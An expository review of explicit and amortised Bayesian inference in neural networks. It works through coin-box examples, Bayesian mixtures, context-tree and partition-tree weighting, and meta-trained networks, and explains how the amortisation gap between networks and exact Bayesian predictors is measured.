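# Explicit and amortised Bayesian inference in neural networks: lost posterior information, forgetting and failure out of distribution

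## Bayesian prediction and the networks that imitate it

Bayesian inference is a method for predicting under uncertainty. A Bayesian predictor keeps several possible explanations of its data, gives each one a probability, and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as observations come in. Doing this exactly takes too much computation for most interesting problems, so since the 1990s researchers have trained neural networks in advance to produce the answers that the Bayesian calculation would give, then used the networks in its place. This is called amortised inference because the large amount of computation spent on training is spread over many later answers, each of which takes little computation. Explicit inference instead applies the Bayesian rule, or a direct approximation to it, to every new case.

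Explicit Bayesian inference and a network trained to imitate it often give nearly the same predictions on data that resemble the training data. Differences appear when someone asks which explanations are still plausible, trains the network further, or gives it unfamiliar data.

### The basic terms

Suppose a box holds two coins. One is fair and the other lands heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin without saying which, tosses it three times, and gets three heads.

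A hypothesis is a possible explanation of where the data come from. Here there are two, the fair coin and the 80% coin. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any data arrive, here one half. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true, which is 0.5³ = 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.8³ = 0.512 for the 80% coin. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis given the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives posteriors of about 0.2 for the fair coin and 0.8 for the 80% coin.

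The posterior predictive is the probability of the next observation, averaged over the hypotheses with each weighted by its posterior probability. For heads on the fourth toss, it is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.8, or about 74%. This matches neither coin's own probability of heads, because it also reflects uncertainty about which coin is being tossed. A set of weighted hypotheses that predicts by averaging in this way is called a Bayesian mixture.

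Researchers in this field mostly score a forecast by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The 74% forecast has a log loss of 0.43 bits if the coin lands heads and 1.95 bits if it lands tails. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two forecasts is the average extra log loss from using the second when the first is correct. A network that output 70% where the exact answer is 74% would have a divergence of about 0.006 bits. The divergence is zero only when the forecasts agree, and swapping them generally changes its value.

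A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The usual way to set them is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Hypotheses also have weights, but a hypothesis's weight is its probability, whereas a network weight is a coefficient that usually doesn't represent anything nameable on its own.

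### Two ways to arrive at 74%

A program that does explicit inference on the box of coins stores the two hypotheses and their probabilities, 0.20 and 0.80. After a fourth toss, it multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the result and rescales again. A user can read off the probability that the coin is fair, or add a third coin to the list with one more line of code.

The amortised version stores only network weights, trained by SGD on a very large number of toss sequences from boxes like this one. Given three heads, it outputs a value close to 74%. It has no dedicated variable for the probability of the fair coin, though its internal activity may carry that information. Adding a third coin requires retraining the network.

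A network's predictions can match exact Bayesian predictions very closely. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) tested this on Gaussian processes, a family of priors over curves for which the exact posterior predictive has a formula. They trained a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on artificial datasets drawn from such a prior. In their plots, the network's means and confidence intervals were so close to the exact ones that the researchers marked the differences with red arrows. They then made the settings of the Gaussian process uncertain, which leaves no exact formula. The network came closer to the correct predictions than two standard approximations did and, once trained, was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

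*Universal priors* (2026) gives a more recent comparison, for estimation problems where the prior is unknown. It tested a pretrained transformer with two, five or ten candidate priors, few enough to compute the exact Bayesian estimator. The transformer came very close to that estimator, with the gap measured relative to the estimator's own regret, or excess error. The experimenters chose candidates that made this regret large, so the result is better evidence of relative than of absolute accuracy.

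### Three meanings of "Bayesian"

Neural network researchers use "Bayesian" for at least three different things, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

In a Bayesian neural network, the hypotheses are settings of the network's weights. The designer chooses a prior over the weights and updates it on the data to get a posterior. A prediction is then an average over the predictions of all possible settings, weighted by their posterior probability. Computing this average exactly is infeasible in practice, so it has to be approximated. Some methods draw samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each setting in proportion to its posterior probability, which can be accurate but very slow. Variational inference instead fits a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, as closely as possible to the posterior.

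An inference network has ordinary weights, one number each, and outputs a posterior over something else. The best-known case is the variational autoencoder of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Their model treats each data point x, say an image, as the product of hidden variables z that nobody observes. One network, the encoder, takes the image and returns a mean and a spread for each hidden variable, which amounts to an approximate posterior q(z|x). A second network, the decoder, maps hidden variables back to images. Training rests on an identity:

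log p(x) = KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ) + L

Here p(z|x) is the exact posterior. The KL term is intractable, but it is never negative, so L is a lower bound on log p(x). L itself can be estimated. For a given decoder, log p(x) does not depend on the encoder, so any change to the encoder that raises L must shrink its divergence from the exact posterior. Neural posterior estimation is a related method for scientists who have a simulator. They run the simulator under many parameter settings and train a network to output a posterior over the settings, given the simulated result.

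A predictive network skips all of this and outputs only the posterior predictive, in this case 74%, with no information about the coins. Müller and colleagues' prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) model the prediction directly, "without ever instantiating the posterior". Language models have the same kind of output, a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Predictive networks are the main subject from here on.

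Encoders and predictive networks differ in training as well as in output. Kingma and Welling's KL term averages over the encoder's own output distribution, so it only lightly penalises an encoder for leaving out a possibility that the exact posterior allows. A predictive network is trained with log loss, which averages over what actually happens and heavily penalises giving a low probability to something that then occurs.

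Müller and colleagues trained a PFN on data from randomly drawn small networks, so that its target was the posterior predictive of a Bayesian neural network. The PFN approximated that target orders of magnitude faster than MCMC or variational inference. It was not itself a Bayesian neural network, because it had a single fixed setting of its weights and no posterior over them.

### Learning in training and learning in use

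"Learning", like "Bayesian", is ambiguous. It can mean that SGD changes the network's weights during training, or that the network's predictions improve during use as it receives more data about the current case. In the second sense the weights stay fixed, and the predictions improve because the network's internal state changes with each input.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, illustrate this with a coin whose bias is initially equally likely to be any value between zero and one. The exact Bayesian probability that the next toss is heads is then (h + 1)/(t + 2), where h is the number of heads so far and t the number of tosses. After three heads in three tosses, it is 4/5. An exact predictor needs to store only the counts of heads and tails. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same state.

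The group trained a small recurrent network, one that carries a memory state from each step to the next, on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten tosses long. The network had 20 memory cells and was not instructed to count anything. With the weights frozen, the researchers recorded the memory states and plotted them in two dimensions, where they formed a lattice closely resembling the grid of head and tail counts. So the network had learned a procedure for tracking evidence during training, and in use it applied that procedure to gather evidence about one coin. Wiping the memory state removes the evidence about the coin but leaves the procedure intact.

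In language models, the use phase is called in-context learning. A user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern with its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning returns to the first phase by training the model further on new examples. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, describes prompting as updating the posterior and fine-tuning as changing the prior and the hypotheses themselves.

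### From the Helmholtz machine to language models

This shortcut was in use before it was called amortised inference. In *The Helmholtz Machine*, Dayan, Hinton and colleagues (1995) worked on models that generate patterns from hidden causes. Each pattern could have arisen in exponentially many ways, too many to sum over. Their machine therefore used a separate set of "recognition" connections, running from the pattern back to its causes, to produce a compact approximation to the posterior. Training raised a lower bound on the probability of the data, as it does in the variational autoencoder.

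Eighteen years later, Kingma and Welling made the scheme easy to train with ordinary SGD. Training had been hard because the encoder's output passes through a random draw, and the standard way to estimate a gradient through such a draw was too noisy to use. They rewrote the draw as z = μ + σε, where the encoder produces the mean μ and the spread σ, and a separate noise term ε supplies all the randomness. SGD can then adjust μ and σ directly.

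*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) cites Gershman and Goodman's *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2014) for the term "amortised inference". Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman had already used it in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (2013) to describe the situation of a person or robot that faces many similar inference problems and can do part of the work in advance. Because their learned shortcuts could be wrong, they used them only to propose explanations, and corrected for the errors with an accept-or-reject step from MCMC.

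Gershman and Goodman's paper is about amortised inference in people. They told 146 participants about a hierarchy of military officers exposed to bribery, in which an officer defects with probability 0.7 if the superior defects and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal, and then asked who had defected. Some participants answered a simple question before a harder one that contained it, and their answers to the first predicted their answers to the second (a correlation of 0.28). For participants who answered the two in the opposite order, the correlation was not significant. Amortisation here means caching, or storing one answer and reusing it inside another. The sense that has lasted is the looser one that applies to neural networks, which share one set of weights among all questions and need not store any particular answer.

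Earlier networks mostly produced posteriors over hidden causes, but in 2018 a group at DeepMind turned to predictions. *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2018) and its companion paper, *Neural Processes* (2018), took up the task that Gaussian processes perform, predicting a function's values at new points from its values at observed ones. The group objected that good priors for Gaussian processes are hard to design and that the computation scales badly with the number of points. *The Gaussian Neural Process* (2021) defines neural processes as models that learn a map from observed data to posterior predictive distributions. The early conditional version could not represent correlations between errors at neighbouring points.

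Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it becomes quick at new ones. In memory-based meta-learning, all adaptation to a new task happens in the network's internal state. Ortega and colleagues (2019) showed that the predictor with the lowest expected log loss over a distribution of tasks is exactly the Bayesian mixture over those tasks. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with exact solutions on prediction and gambling tasks. The networks' behaviour matched the exact solutions, and their internal organisation was similar enough that one system could approximately simulate the other.

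PFNs followed in 2021. Müller and colleagues generated all of their training data from a prior they chose, so they could say precisely what the network was supposed to approximate. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied the Bayesian interpretation to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" leads GPT-3 to favour "Polish". They argue that the hypotheses are latent concepts, such as the usual layout of a short biography, and that the examples in the prompt concentrate the posterior on the right concept.

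The prompt is an odd text, because real biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that prediction still becomes optimal as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the odd format destroys. But the proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, so it applies to a real network only so far as the network matches the Bayesian mixture. In their experiments, larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, a result the proof does not cover.

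Researchers still dispute whether large language models closely match a Bayesian mixture. Genewein and colleagues, in a review mostly of their own group's work, hold that such models are best understood as amortised Bayesian predictors. They also cite tests in which Falck and others found that leading language models systematically violate a consistency condition that Bayesian inference must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Genewein and colleagues attribute the violations to the amortisation gap, the divergence between the exact Bayesian answer and the network's. Under their theory, the gap is guaranteed to be zero only if the network has enough capacity and is trained perfectly.

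## How an explicit mixture stores and updates beliefs

Measuring an amortisation gap requires the exact Bayesian answer, and an explicit mixture is the usual way to compute it. Each hypothesis in the mixture is a complete predictor that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given any sequence of past ones.

### The update rule, with three coins

Suppose a box holds three equally common coins, which land heads with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Someone draws one and tosses it repeatedly. Write μ for a hypothesis (here, one of the coins), w(μ) for its prior weight, which is 1/3, and μ(x) for the probability it gives to a sequence of tosses x. The mixture's probability for the sequence is

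ξ(x) = Σ w(μ) μ(x)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The forecast that the next observation will be a is ξ(xa)/ξ(x), the probability of the longer sequence divided by that of the shorter one. As Hutter shows in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, the same forecast comes from keeping a running weight w(μ|x) for each hypothesis and applying two formulas:

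Prediction: ξ(a|x) = Σ w(μ|x) μ(a|x)

Update: w(μ|xa) = w(μ|x) × μ(a|x) / ξ(a|x)

A hypothesis gains weight when the observation was more probable under that hypothesis than under the mixture as a whole, and loses weight when the observation was less probable.

Before any tosses, the mixture's probability of heads is 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, the update multiplies the three weights by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and divides each result by 0.5. The fair coin keeps its weight of 1/3 because its probability of heads was the same as the mixture's. The mixture's new probability of heads is 0.067 × 0.1 + 0.333 × 0.5 + 0.600 × 0.9 = 0.713.

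| Tosses so far | Weight of 0.1 coin | Weight of 0.5 coin | Weight of 0.9 coin | Chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Heads | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.713 |
| Heads, heads | 0.009 | 0.234 | 0.757 | 0.799 |
| Heads, tails | 0.209 | 0.581 | 0.209 | 0.500 |

### A bound on the cost of not knowing

Someone who knew which coin was in play would forecast better than the mixture. The total advantage has a limit, and the proof takes two lines. Every term in the sum for ξ(x) is zero or positive, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

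ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + log(1/w(μ))

The left side is the mixture's total log loss over the sequence, and −log μ(x) is the total log loss of hypothesis μ. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds that of μ by at most log(1/w(μ)), however long the sequence. For the three coins this bound is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Over ten heads in a row, the 0.9 coin has a total loss of 1.52 bits and the mixture 3.10, so the excess almost equals the bound. The first three tosses account for 1.35 bits of that excess.

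This argument holds wherever the data came from. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, state that for any sequence, the mixture's excess over the hypothesis that did best on that sequence lies between zero and log(1/w). The lower limit means that a plain mixture never beats its best member.

A guarantee about the truth also requires the real source to be on the list with a positive weight. Hutter then bounds the expected KL divergence between the true forecasts and the mixture's, summed over all time steps, by the same log(1/w). For the three coins, the mixture's forecast will therefore differ from the true probability by more than 0.1 on at most about 55 tosses on average, even in an endless run. The bound holds even if the tosses are not independent, and the source may change over time, provided that some hypothesis on the list describes the change.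 If the true source is missing but a listed hypothesis stays within a total divergence c of it, the bound grows by c.

With equal prior weights, the bound grows only as the logarithm of the number of hypotheses (*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*), so it is at most 20 bits for a million hypotheses. For hypotheses with d continuous parameters, Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a bound that grows as (d/2) log n after n observations. For one coin of completely unknown bias, this bound grows by half a bit each time the number of observations doubles.

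### What the stored weights make possible

The order of the tosses does not affect the weights, as with the coin of unknown bias described earlier, because all three hypotheses treat the tosses as independent. Order does matter, and should, for hypotheses in which each toss depends on earlier ones, such as "the next toss usually repeats the last one".

A weight can become tiny, but it reaches zero only if the data are impossible under its hypothesis. After ten heads, the 0.1 coin has a weight of about 3 in 10 billion, but each later tail multiplies its weight relative to the 0.9 coin's by nine. (A program has to store the weights as logarithms to preserve this, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds extremely small numbers to zero.) The weight of a two-headed coin would fall to zero at the first tail and stay there. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero also stays at zero. This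 is a problem for smooth priors over a continuous range, which give probability zero to any single value. As Hutter (2007) observes, most such priors can never confirm a universal claim, such as "this coin always lands heads", however many heads come up.

The prior is a list of numbers that anyone can read and change, even after the data have arrived. Suppose that after one head we learn that half the coins in the box are 0.1 coins and a quarter are of each of the other two kinds. We can correct the weights without revisiting the data by multiplying each one by the ratio of its new prior to its old prior, then rescaling. The weights become 0.125, 0.313 and 0.563, and the predicted probability of heads drops from 0.713 to 0.675.

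The weights also show why a forecast is uncertain. A single coin with a known 0.713 chance of heads would give the same forecast as the mixture after one head, but all the uncertainty would come from the randomness of the toss. The mixture's uncertainty about the next toss is 0.864 bits, measured by entropy (the average log loss a forecaster expects from its own forecast). Someone who knew which coin was being tossed would still have 0.646 bits of uncertainty on average. The remaining 0.218 bits come from not knowing which coin it is, and more tosses can remove them.

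### Exact mixtures over very large classes

Three coins are easy to track, but useful lists of hypotheses can be far too long to go through one by one. Two algorithms from data compression compute exact mixtures over such lists without doing so.

The first is Context Tree Weighting (CTW), which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995) introduced in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*. Its hypotheses are sources of 0s and 1s in which the next symbol depends on a variable number of recent symbols. For instance, if the last symbol was 1, it alone might matter, but if it was 0, the symbol before it might matter too. A tree describes each source. Its leaves are the recent histories that matter (here 1, 00 and 10), and each leaf has its own unknown probability that the next symbol is 1. With at most five symbols of memory there are 458,330 possible trees, and each extra symbol roughly squares the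 number.

CTW keeps a count, for every recent history s, of the 0s and 1s that followed it. From these counts it calculates Pₑ(s), the probability of those symbols averaged over all values of the unknown chance. The averaging uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, which after a zeros and b ones forecasts a 1 with probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). The algorithm then works from the longest histories back to the shortest:

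P(s) = ½ Pₑ(s) + ½ P(0s) P(1s)

Here 0s and 1s denote the history s extended one symbol further into the past, and at the maximum length P(s) equals Pₑ(s). The first term covers the case in which memory stops at s, and the second covers the case in which it reaches further back. P(0s) and P(1s) are each a sum over smaller trees, so multiplying them accounts for every pairing of those trees without computing each one separately. The value at the root is the exact mixture over every tree.

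The mixture can be computed by hand for a short sequence such as 0110100, preceded by a 0, with at most one symbol of memory. The model with no memory counts four 0s and three 1s, which have a KT probability of 5/2048. The model with one symbol of memory counts separately after each preceding symbol. It finds two 0s and two 1s after a 0 (probability 3/128), and two 0s and one 1 after a 1 (probability 1/16), and the product of these probabilities is 3/2048. The mixture probability is the average of the two models' probabilities, 4/2048. Each model's exact posterior probability is its share of their total, which is 5/8 for no memory and 3/8 for one symbol. Willems and colleagues work through the same sequence with up to three symbols of memory, which allows 26 trees. The mixture probability is then 95/32768, and the posterior probability of no memory is 42%.

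Each new symbol changes the counts only for the histories that immediately preceded it, so the running time grows linearly with the length of the data. The prior is also explicit, and a tree's probability under it halves with each node that is shallower than the maximum depth. The three-leaf tree above therefore has prior probability 1/32 when memory can reach three symbols. Not knowing the tree then adds at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits to the total log loss, the same log(1/w) as before. Not knowing the chance at a leaf adds at most about ½ log₂ n + 1 further bits, where n is the number of symbols seen at that leaf.

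Later work got much more than a forecast from the same calculation. In *Bayesian context trees* (2020), Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues extended it to larger alphabets and showed how to compute the exact posterior probability of any tree and list the k most probable ones. They applied it to a recording of nerve impulses with about four million observations, using memory lengths of up to 1,500. *Truly Bayesian Entropy Estimation* (2022) added a way to draw independent samples from the exact posterior over trees. Users can also edit the prior with *bacontrees* (2026), a package for the statistics language R, by choosing prior weights for each node. The original CTW is one of many possible settings.

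CTW assumes that the source's rules stay fixed. The second algorithm, Partition Tree Weighting (PTW), allows them to change. Veness, White and colleagues (2012), in *Partition Tree Weighting*, apply CTW's recursion to stretches of time instead of histories. PTW starts from any simple predictor ρ, such as the KT estimator, and considers many ways of cutting the sequence into segments, with ρ starting afresh in each one:

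PTW(x) = ½ ρ(x) + ½ PTW(first half of x) PTW(second half of x)

The prior in effect assigns probability one half to the source changing at the midpoint, probability one half to each resulting half changing at its own midpoint, and so on. This allows five partitions of four observations and 458,330 partitions of 32. For a run of four heads followed by four tails, the data are 70 times as probable with a cut in the middle as with no cut.

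PTW needs time proportional to n log n for n observations, and memory proportional to log n. It achieves this by restricting where cuts can fall. If the source changes somewhere else, PTW has to approximate the change with several shorter segments, up to ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 times the true number. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) report in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that an older method by Willems allows a cut anywhere but takes time proportional to n². They trained networks to imitate both methods. In Veness and colleagues' tests on artificial data, PTW did clearly better than the other methods when the source changed only a few times, but a slower method did slightly better when changes were frequent.

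### Where exact mixtures fail

CTW and PTW are efficient because their hypotheses share parts. For k hypotheses with nothing in common, a mixture has to update k separate weights after every observation, and for most rich classes nobody knows a faster method. Solomonoff induction is an extreme case, a mixture over all computer programs that gives shorter programs more weight. It would learn to predict any computable source, but no computer can calculate it. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) lists CTW among the practical approximations to Solomonoff induction.

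Misspecification is a more serious problem because the weights do not reveal it. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) sets out the standard result that if the list is finite and every hypothesis on it is wrong, the posterior normally concentrates on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Suppose the coin actually lands heads 70% of the time. The fair coin is the closest of the three, and after 100 typical tosses its weight is more than 1,000 times that of the 0.9 coin. The mixture becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis, and however much data it sees, it keeps losing about 0.12 bits per toss compared with predicting the true probability. An equal blend of the 0.5 and 0.9 coins would predict exactly 0.7, but updating moves the weights away from that blend because Bayes' rule treats each coin as a candidate for having produced all the data on its own.

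The closest hypothesis may not be useful. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that KL divergence is very sensitive to outliers, so a few corrupted observations can determine which hypothesis is closest. With richer hypothesis classes, the posterior may not settle at all. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted regression models that assumed constant noise to data whose noise varied. As the data grew, the posterior favoured increasingly complex models. Their fix raises the likelihood to a power learned from the data, usually below one, so that each observation changes the weights less.

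Plain mixtures are also slow to recover when the source changes. Suppose someone secretly swaps the 0.9 coin for the 0.1 coin after 100 tosses, 90 of them heads. With typical results, the 0.9 coin keeps the largest weight for about 27 more tosses, although nine in ten of them land tails. The fair coin then has the largest weight, because it explains the whole record better than either other coin. The correct coin gains the largest weight only about 380 tosses after the swap.

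The delay can arise even when the source stays the same, if the hypotheses learn at different speeds. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, predicted the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two models, one using the previous character and the other the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The other model predicted better from then on, but the mixture did not follow it until about character 310,000, when that model had made up the deficit.

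Both cases implicitly assume that one hypothesis is best throughout. Putting the prior on sequences of hypotheses, such as "the 0.9 coin for 100 tosses, then the 0.1 coin", removes this assumption. Van Erven and colleagues' version began to follow a model almost as soon as it became the better predictor. Herbster and Warmuth's Fixed Share algorithm does something similar by redistributing a little weight among the hypotheses at every step. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) explains that this is equivalent to weighting every possible switching sequence under a special prior, which keeps the amount of computation low.

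If each coin loses 1% of its weight before every toss and the total is split equally among the three, no coin can start a toss with a weight below 0.0033. Three tails in a row are then enough to put the 0.1 coin ahead of the 0.9 coin, whatever came before. However, old evidence loses influence even when it is still relevant. If nobody ever swaps the coin, the sharing can add almost 10 bits of loss per thousand tosses. Koolen and de Rooij count it as a drawback of Fixed Share that the user has to set the switching rate in advance and that a poor choice adds loss at every step.

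### What approximate explicit methods lose

When an exact mixture can't be computed, the usual substitute is a set of samples from the posterior, which can miss probable hypotheses. Kontoyiannis and colleagues built an MCMC sampler for context trees that adds or removes one set of branches at a time. They note that such random walks commonly have difficulty moving between separated modes, which are clusters of probable hypotheses with improbable ones in between. A walk that starts in one cluster may stay there for the whole run, and its samples then won't show that the other exists. To address this, they let the sampler jump directly to any of the k most probable trees. They also could compare how often it visited each of those trees with the tree's exact posterior probability, a check that most users of MCMC can't make because they have no exact answer.

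Particle filters are sampling methods for data that arrive one observation at a time. A basic filter keeps a fixed number of guesses, called particles, and after each observation redraws them in proportion to how well they predicted it. Hypotheses with small weights can disappear in the redraw. After two heads, the 0.1 coin has an exact weight of 0.009. If a filter draws 100 particles independently from that posterior, there is a 39% chance that none of them is the 0.1 coin. In the exact mixture, a long run of tails would make that coin the most probable hypothesis. A filter that has lost the coin cannot recover it, however many tails follow, unless the designer has added a way to introduce new particles.

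## Training a network to reproduce the mixture's predictions

A program that runs an exact mixture has to calculate the probability of the data under every hypothesis. Training a network to imitate the mixture requires only a way to draw hypotheses at random and generate data from them, and no step of the training applies Bayes' rule.

### The training loop

Genewein and colleagues set out the procedure as three repeated steps:

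1. Draw a task τ from the training prior ψ. A task is one possible source of data, such as a coin from a box.
2. Generate a sequence of observations from that task.
3. Have the network predict each observation from the ones before it, add up its log losses, and adjust its weights by SGD to make the total smaller.

The box holds three equally common coins that land heads with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. To train the network, a program repeatedly picks a coin, tosses it ten times, scores the network's ten forecasts and adjusts the weights slightly. The network never receives the coin's identity, either as an input or as a training target.

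The network can still learn to make the mixture's predictions. In a million training sequences, about 357,000 begin with two heads, and about 285,000 of those continue with a third. The network receives the same input in all 357,000 cases, so it gives the same output. The output with the lowest average log loss is the proportion of those cases in which the third toss lands heads, 285/357, or about 0.80, which is also the mixture's prediction after two heads. The two match because the mixture's posterior weight for the 0.9 coin at that point is 0.757, and the same proportion of the training sequences that begin with two heads come from that coin, so averaging over those sequences weights the coins as the posterior does.

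A PFN is trained the same way, but on datasets instead of sequences. The program draws a task, generates a table of examples from it, and gives the network some rows with their labels (the context) and other rows without them (the queries). The loss is the log loss on the missing labels.

### Why the mixture is the best possible predictor

Ortega and colleagues' result, that no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the mixture over the training tasks, takes only a few lines to prove. The loop produces a sequence x with probability

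ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x)

where the sum runs over all tasks. This is the formula for a Bayesian mixture whose prior weights are ψ. Now let q be any other predictor, and q(x) the probability it gives to the whole sequence. On sequences from the loop, its expected log loss exceeds the mixture's by

E[−log q(x)] − E[−log ξ(x)] = E[log( ξ(x)/q(x) )] = KL(ξ ‖ q)

This difference cannot be negative. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

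−KL(ξ ‖ q) = E[log( q(x)/ξ(x) )] ≤ log E[q(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ log 1 = 0

The last inequality holds because E[q(x)/ξ(x)] is the sum of q(x) over the sequences that the loop can produce, and probabilities sum to at most one. The two losses are equal only if q gives the same probability as ξ to each of those sequences.

The result applies only to inputs that the loop produces, because every average in the proof is over sequences from the loop. The network could output anything for other inputs and still be optimal, since those forecasts never enter the loss. If the training sequences have ten tosses, the loss never includes a forecast for an eleventh. Rare inputs have almost as little influence, because an input that appears in a millionth of the training sequences adds only a millionth of its divergence to the average loss. An explicit mixture does not have this restriction, because its update rule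 is the same at the eleventh toss as at the tenth.

The proof also identifies the best function without showing that a real network can reach it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) makes the same point about its own version of the proof. Whether a network reaches that function depends on its capacity and on how well its training works.

### The amortisation gap and its three sources

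For a single input, the amortisation gap is the KL divergence between the exact posterior predictive and the network's forecast. Its average over the training distribution equals the network's expected log loss minus the mixture's, by the equation just proved. Researchers can therefore measure the gap by comparing either forecasts or log losses, but both methods require the exact posterior predictive or a good approximation to it. The training loss alone doesn't reveal the gap, because most of the loss is usually unavoidable. For example, even the exact mixture has an expected loss of 0.72 bits on the toss that follows two heads.

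Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, split the average gap into three parts.

Approximation error is the error that remains when a network has the best weights its architecture allows. Suppose a network for the coin box receives only the most recent toss. It cannot tell two heads in a row from tails followed by heads, so the best probability of heads it can give is 0.713 in both cases. The exact probabilities are 0.799 and 0.5. However long the network trains, its average gap on the third toss is at least 0.061 bits. Genewein and colleagues prove a broader result, that a model with no memory of past observations cannot, in general, converge to the mixture's forecasts, even if it can represent every individual task perfectly.

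Estimation error comes from training on a finite number of sequences. Of 100 sequences from the box, about 36 begin with two heads, and the proportion of those that continue with heads could easily be 0.73 or 0.87 by chance. A network that fits these sequences as well as possible learns the wrong probability. With a million sequences, the typical chance error falls below 0.001. Standard learning theory predicts that this part of the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of training datasets. PFN designers can make it very small because they can always generate more synthetic data.

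Optimisation error arises because SGD usually does not find the weights that best fit the training data. The loss of a large network has many local minima, and a bigger network or a longer training run is not guaranteed to reach a better one.

These parts are easy to separate for three coins but not for real networks. Nobody can compute the best weights of a large network, so an experimenter who finds a gap often cannot tell whether the architecture or the optimiser caused it.

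### Networks that output the posterior itself

The same loop can train a network to output a posterior over tasks, as in neural posterior estimation. The only change is that the third step scores the probability that the network gives to the task τ. The same proof shows that the best output is the exact posterior.

For the coin box, a posterior network would ideally output weights of 0.333, 0.333 and 0.333 before any tosses, and 0.209, 0.581 and 0.209 after one head and one tail. A predictive network would output 0.5 both times. The weights determine the forecast, but different weights can give the same forecast. The disadvantage of a posterior network is that its designer must decide in advance how to describe a task, which is very hard for some priors. Modern PFNs for tables train on random causal graphs, and Hülskamp and colleagues note that the number of possible graphs grows faster than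 exponentially with the number of variables. A predictive network doesn't need a description of the graph because it is trained only to predict labels.

### Tests against exact answers

The size of the gap in practice depends on the problem, the architecture and the training. The earliest systematic comparison, by Mikulik and colleagues, covered ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, each lasting 20 steps. In the prediction tasks, the network forecast coin tosses, draws from three categories, waiting times or measurements that followed a bell curve. The source's parameters were new in every episode. In the gambling tasks, known as two-armed bandits, the network chose repeatedly between two machines with unknown payouts, so each choice gave it both a reward and some information.

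The networks were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. For prediction tasks, the researchers added up the KL divergence of the networks' forecasts from the exact ones over each episode. For bandit tasks, they compared total rewards, since several strategies can be equally good. The close match described earlier held on both kinds of task. Separate training runs behaved differently at first but all converged on it. The bandit networks learned from reward, which the proof for log loss does not cover. But all of these tasks are easy in that the exact predictor needs to store only a few running totals.

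Genewein and colleagues chose a harder problem, in which a coin's bias changes at unannounced times, so the predictor has to estimate both the current bias and when it last changed. They trained five types of network, including LSTMs and transformers, on sequences of 256 tosses, with ten random starting points for each type. The switching times in the training sequences followed either the prior of PTW, the algorithm that allows cuts at midpoints, or the prior of Willems's slower method, which allows a cut anywhere.

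On the PTW prior, the best run of each network type came close to the exact algorithm, though the plain recurrent network had a slightly larger error. The median runs varied more, which suggests optimisation error, since the best runs show that most of these architectures can do the task. On Willems's prior, every run of every network type matched the exact method almost perfectly. At this sequence length, an LSTM therefore gave nearly the same forecasts as the exact method, and because it does a fixed amount of work per toss, its computation grows in proportion to the number of tosses rather than to its square.

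When the bias changed exactly every 20 tosses, the networks learned the schedule. They performed as well as an exact predictor that received the switching times and restarted its counts at each one.

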